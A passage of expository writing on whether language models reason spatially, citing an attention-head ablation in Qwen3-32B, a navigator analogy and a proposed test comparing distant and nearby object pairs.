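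Russin and colleagues disabled 32 attention heads, components that pick out relevant parts of the text, in the open model Qwen3-32B. The model then did worse at reasoning about relations in the prompt, but about as well as before on familiar orderings. Erasing the part of its activity that encoded familiar orderings had the opposite effect. A model might therefore pass this criterion by reasoning step by step, without using the map-like representations it learned in training.

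A model may well pass that way, but the claim would still be true. A navigator who works out a ship's position from its speed and heading is also doing arithmetic, and few people would say that the navigator isn't reasoning about space. The arithmetic is spatial because it follows the structure of the layout, which the model has to find in the words. The points game also involves more geometry than it seems to, because its two independent quantities form a plane and the referee's rule is a quarter-turn of that plane.

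A pass wouldn't establish that the model holds one layout and uses it to answer, so the objection is correct on that point. Researchers could test for a layout by describing ten objects and then asking about many pairs. If the model has built one, objects mentioned many sentences apart should be about as easy to compare as objects mentioned close together. If it works through the sentences again for each question, the distant pairs should be harder. Even this evidence would be indirect, and a claim about an inner map would still need a causal intervention.

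The objection is also right that the test covers only a narrow part of spatial reasoning. Every object in it is a point with no shape or size, and no object can block the view of another. A model could get full marks and still be unable to work out whether a sofa will fit through a door.
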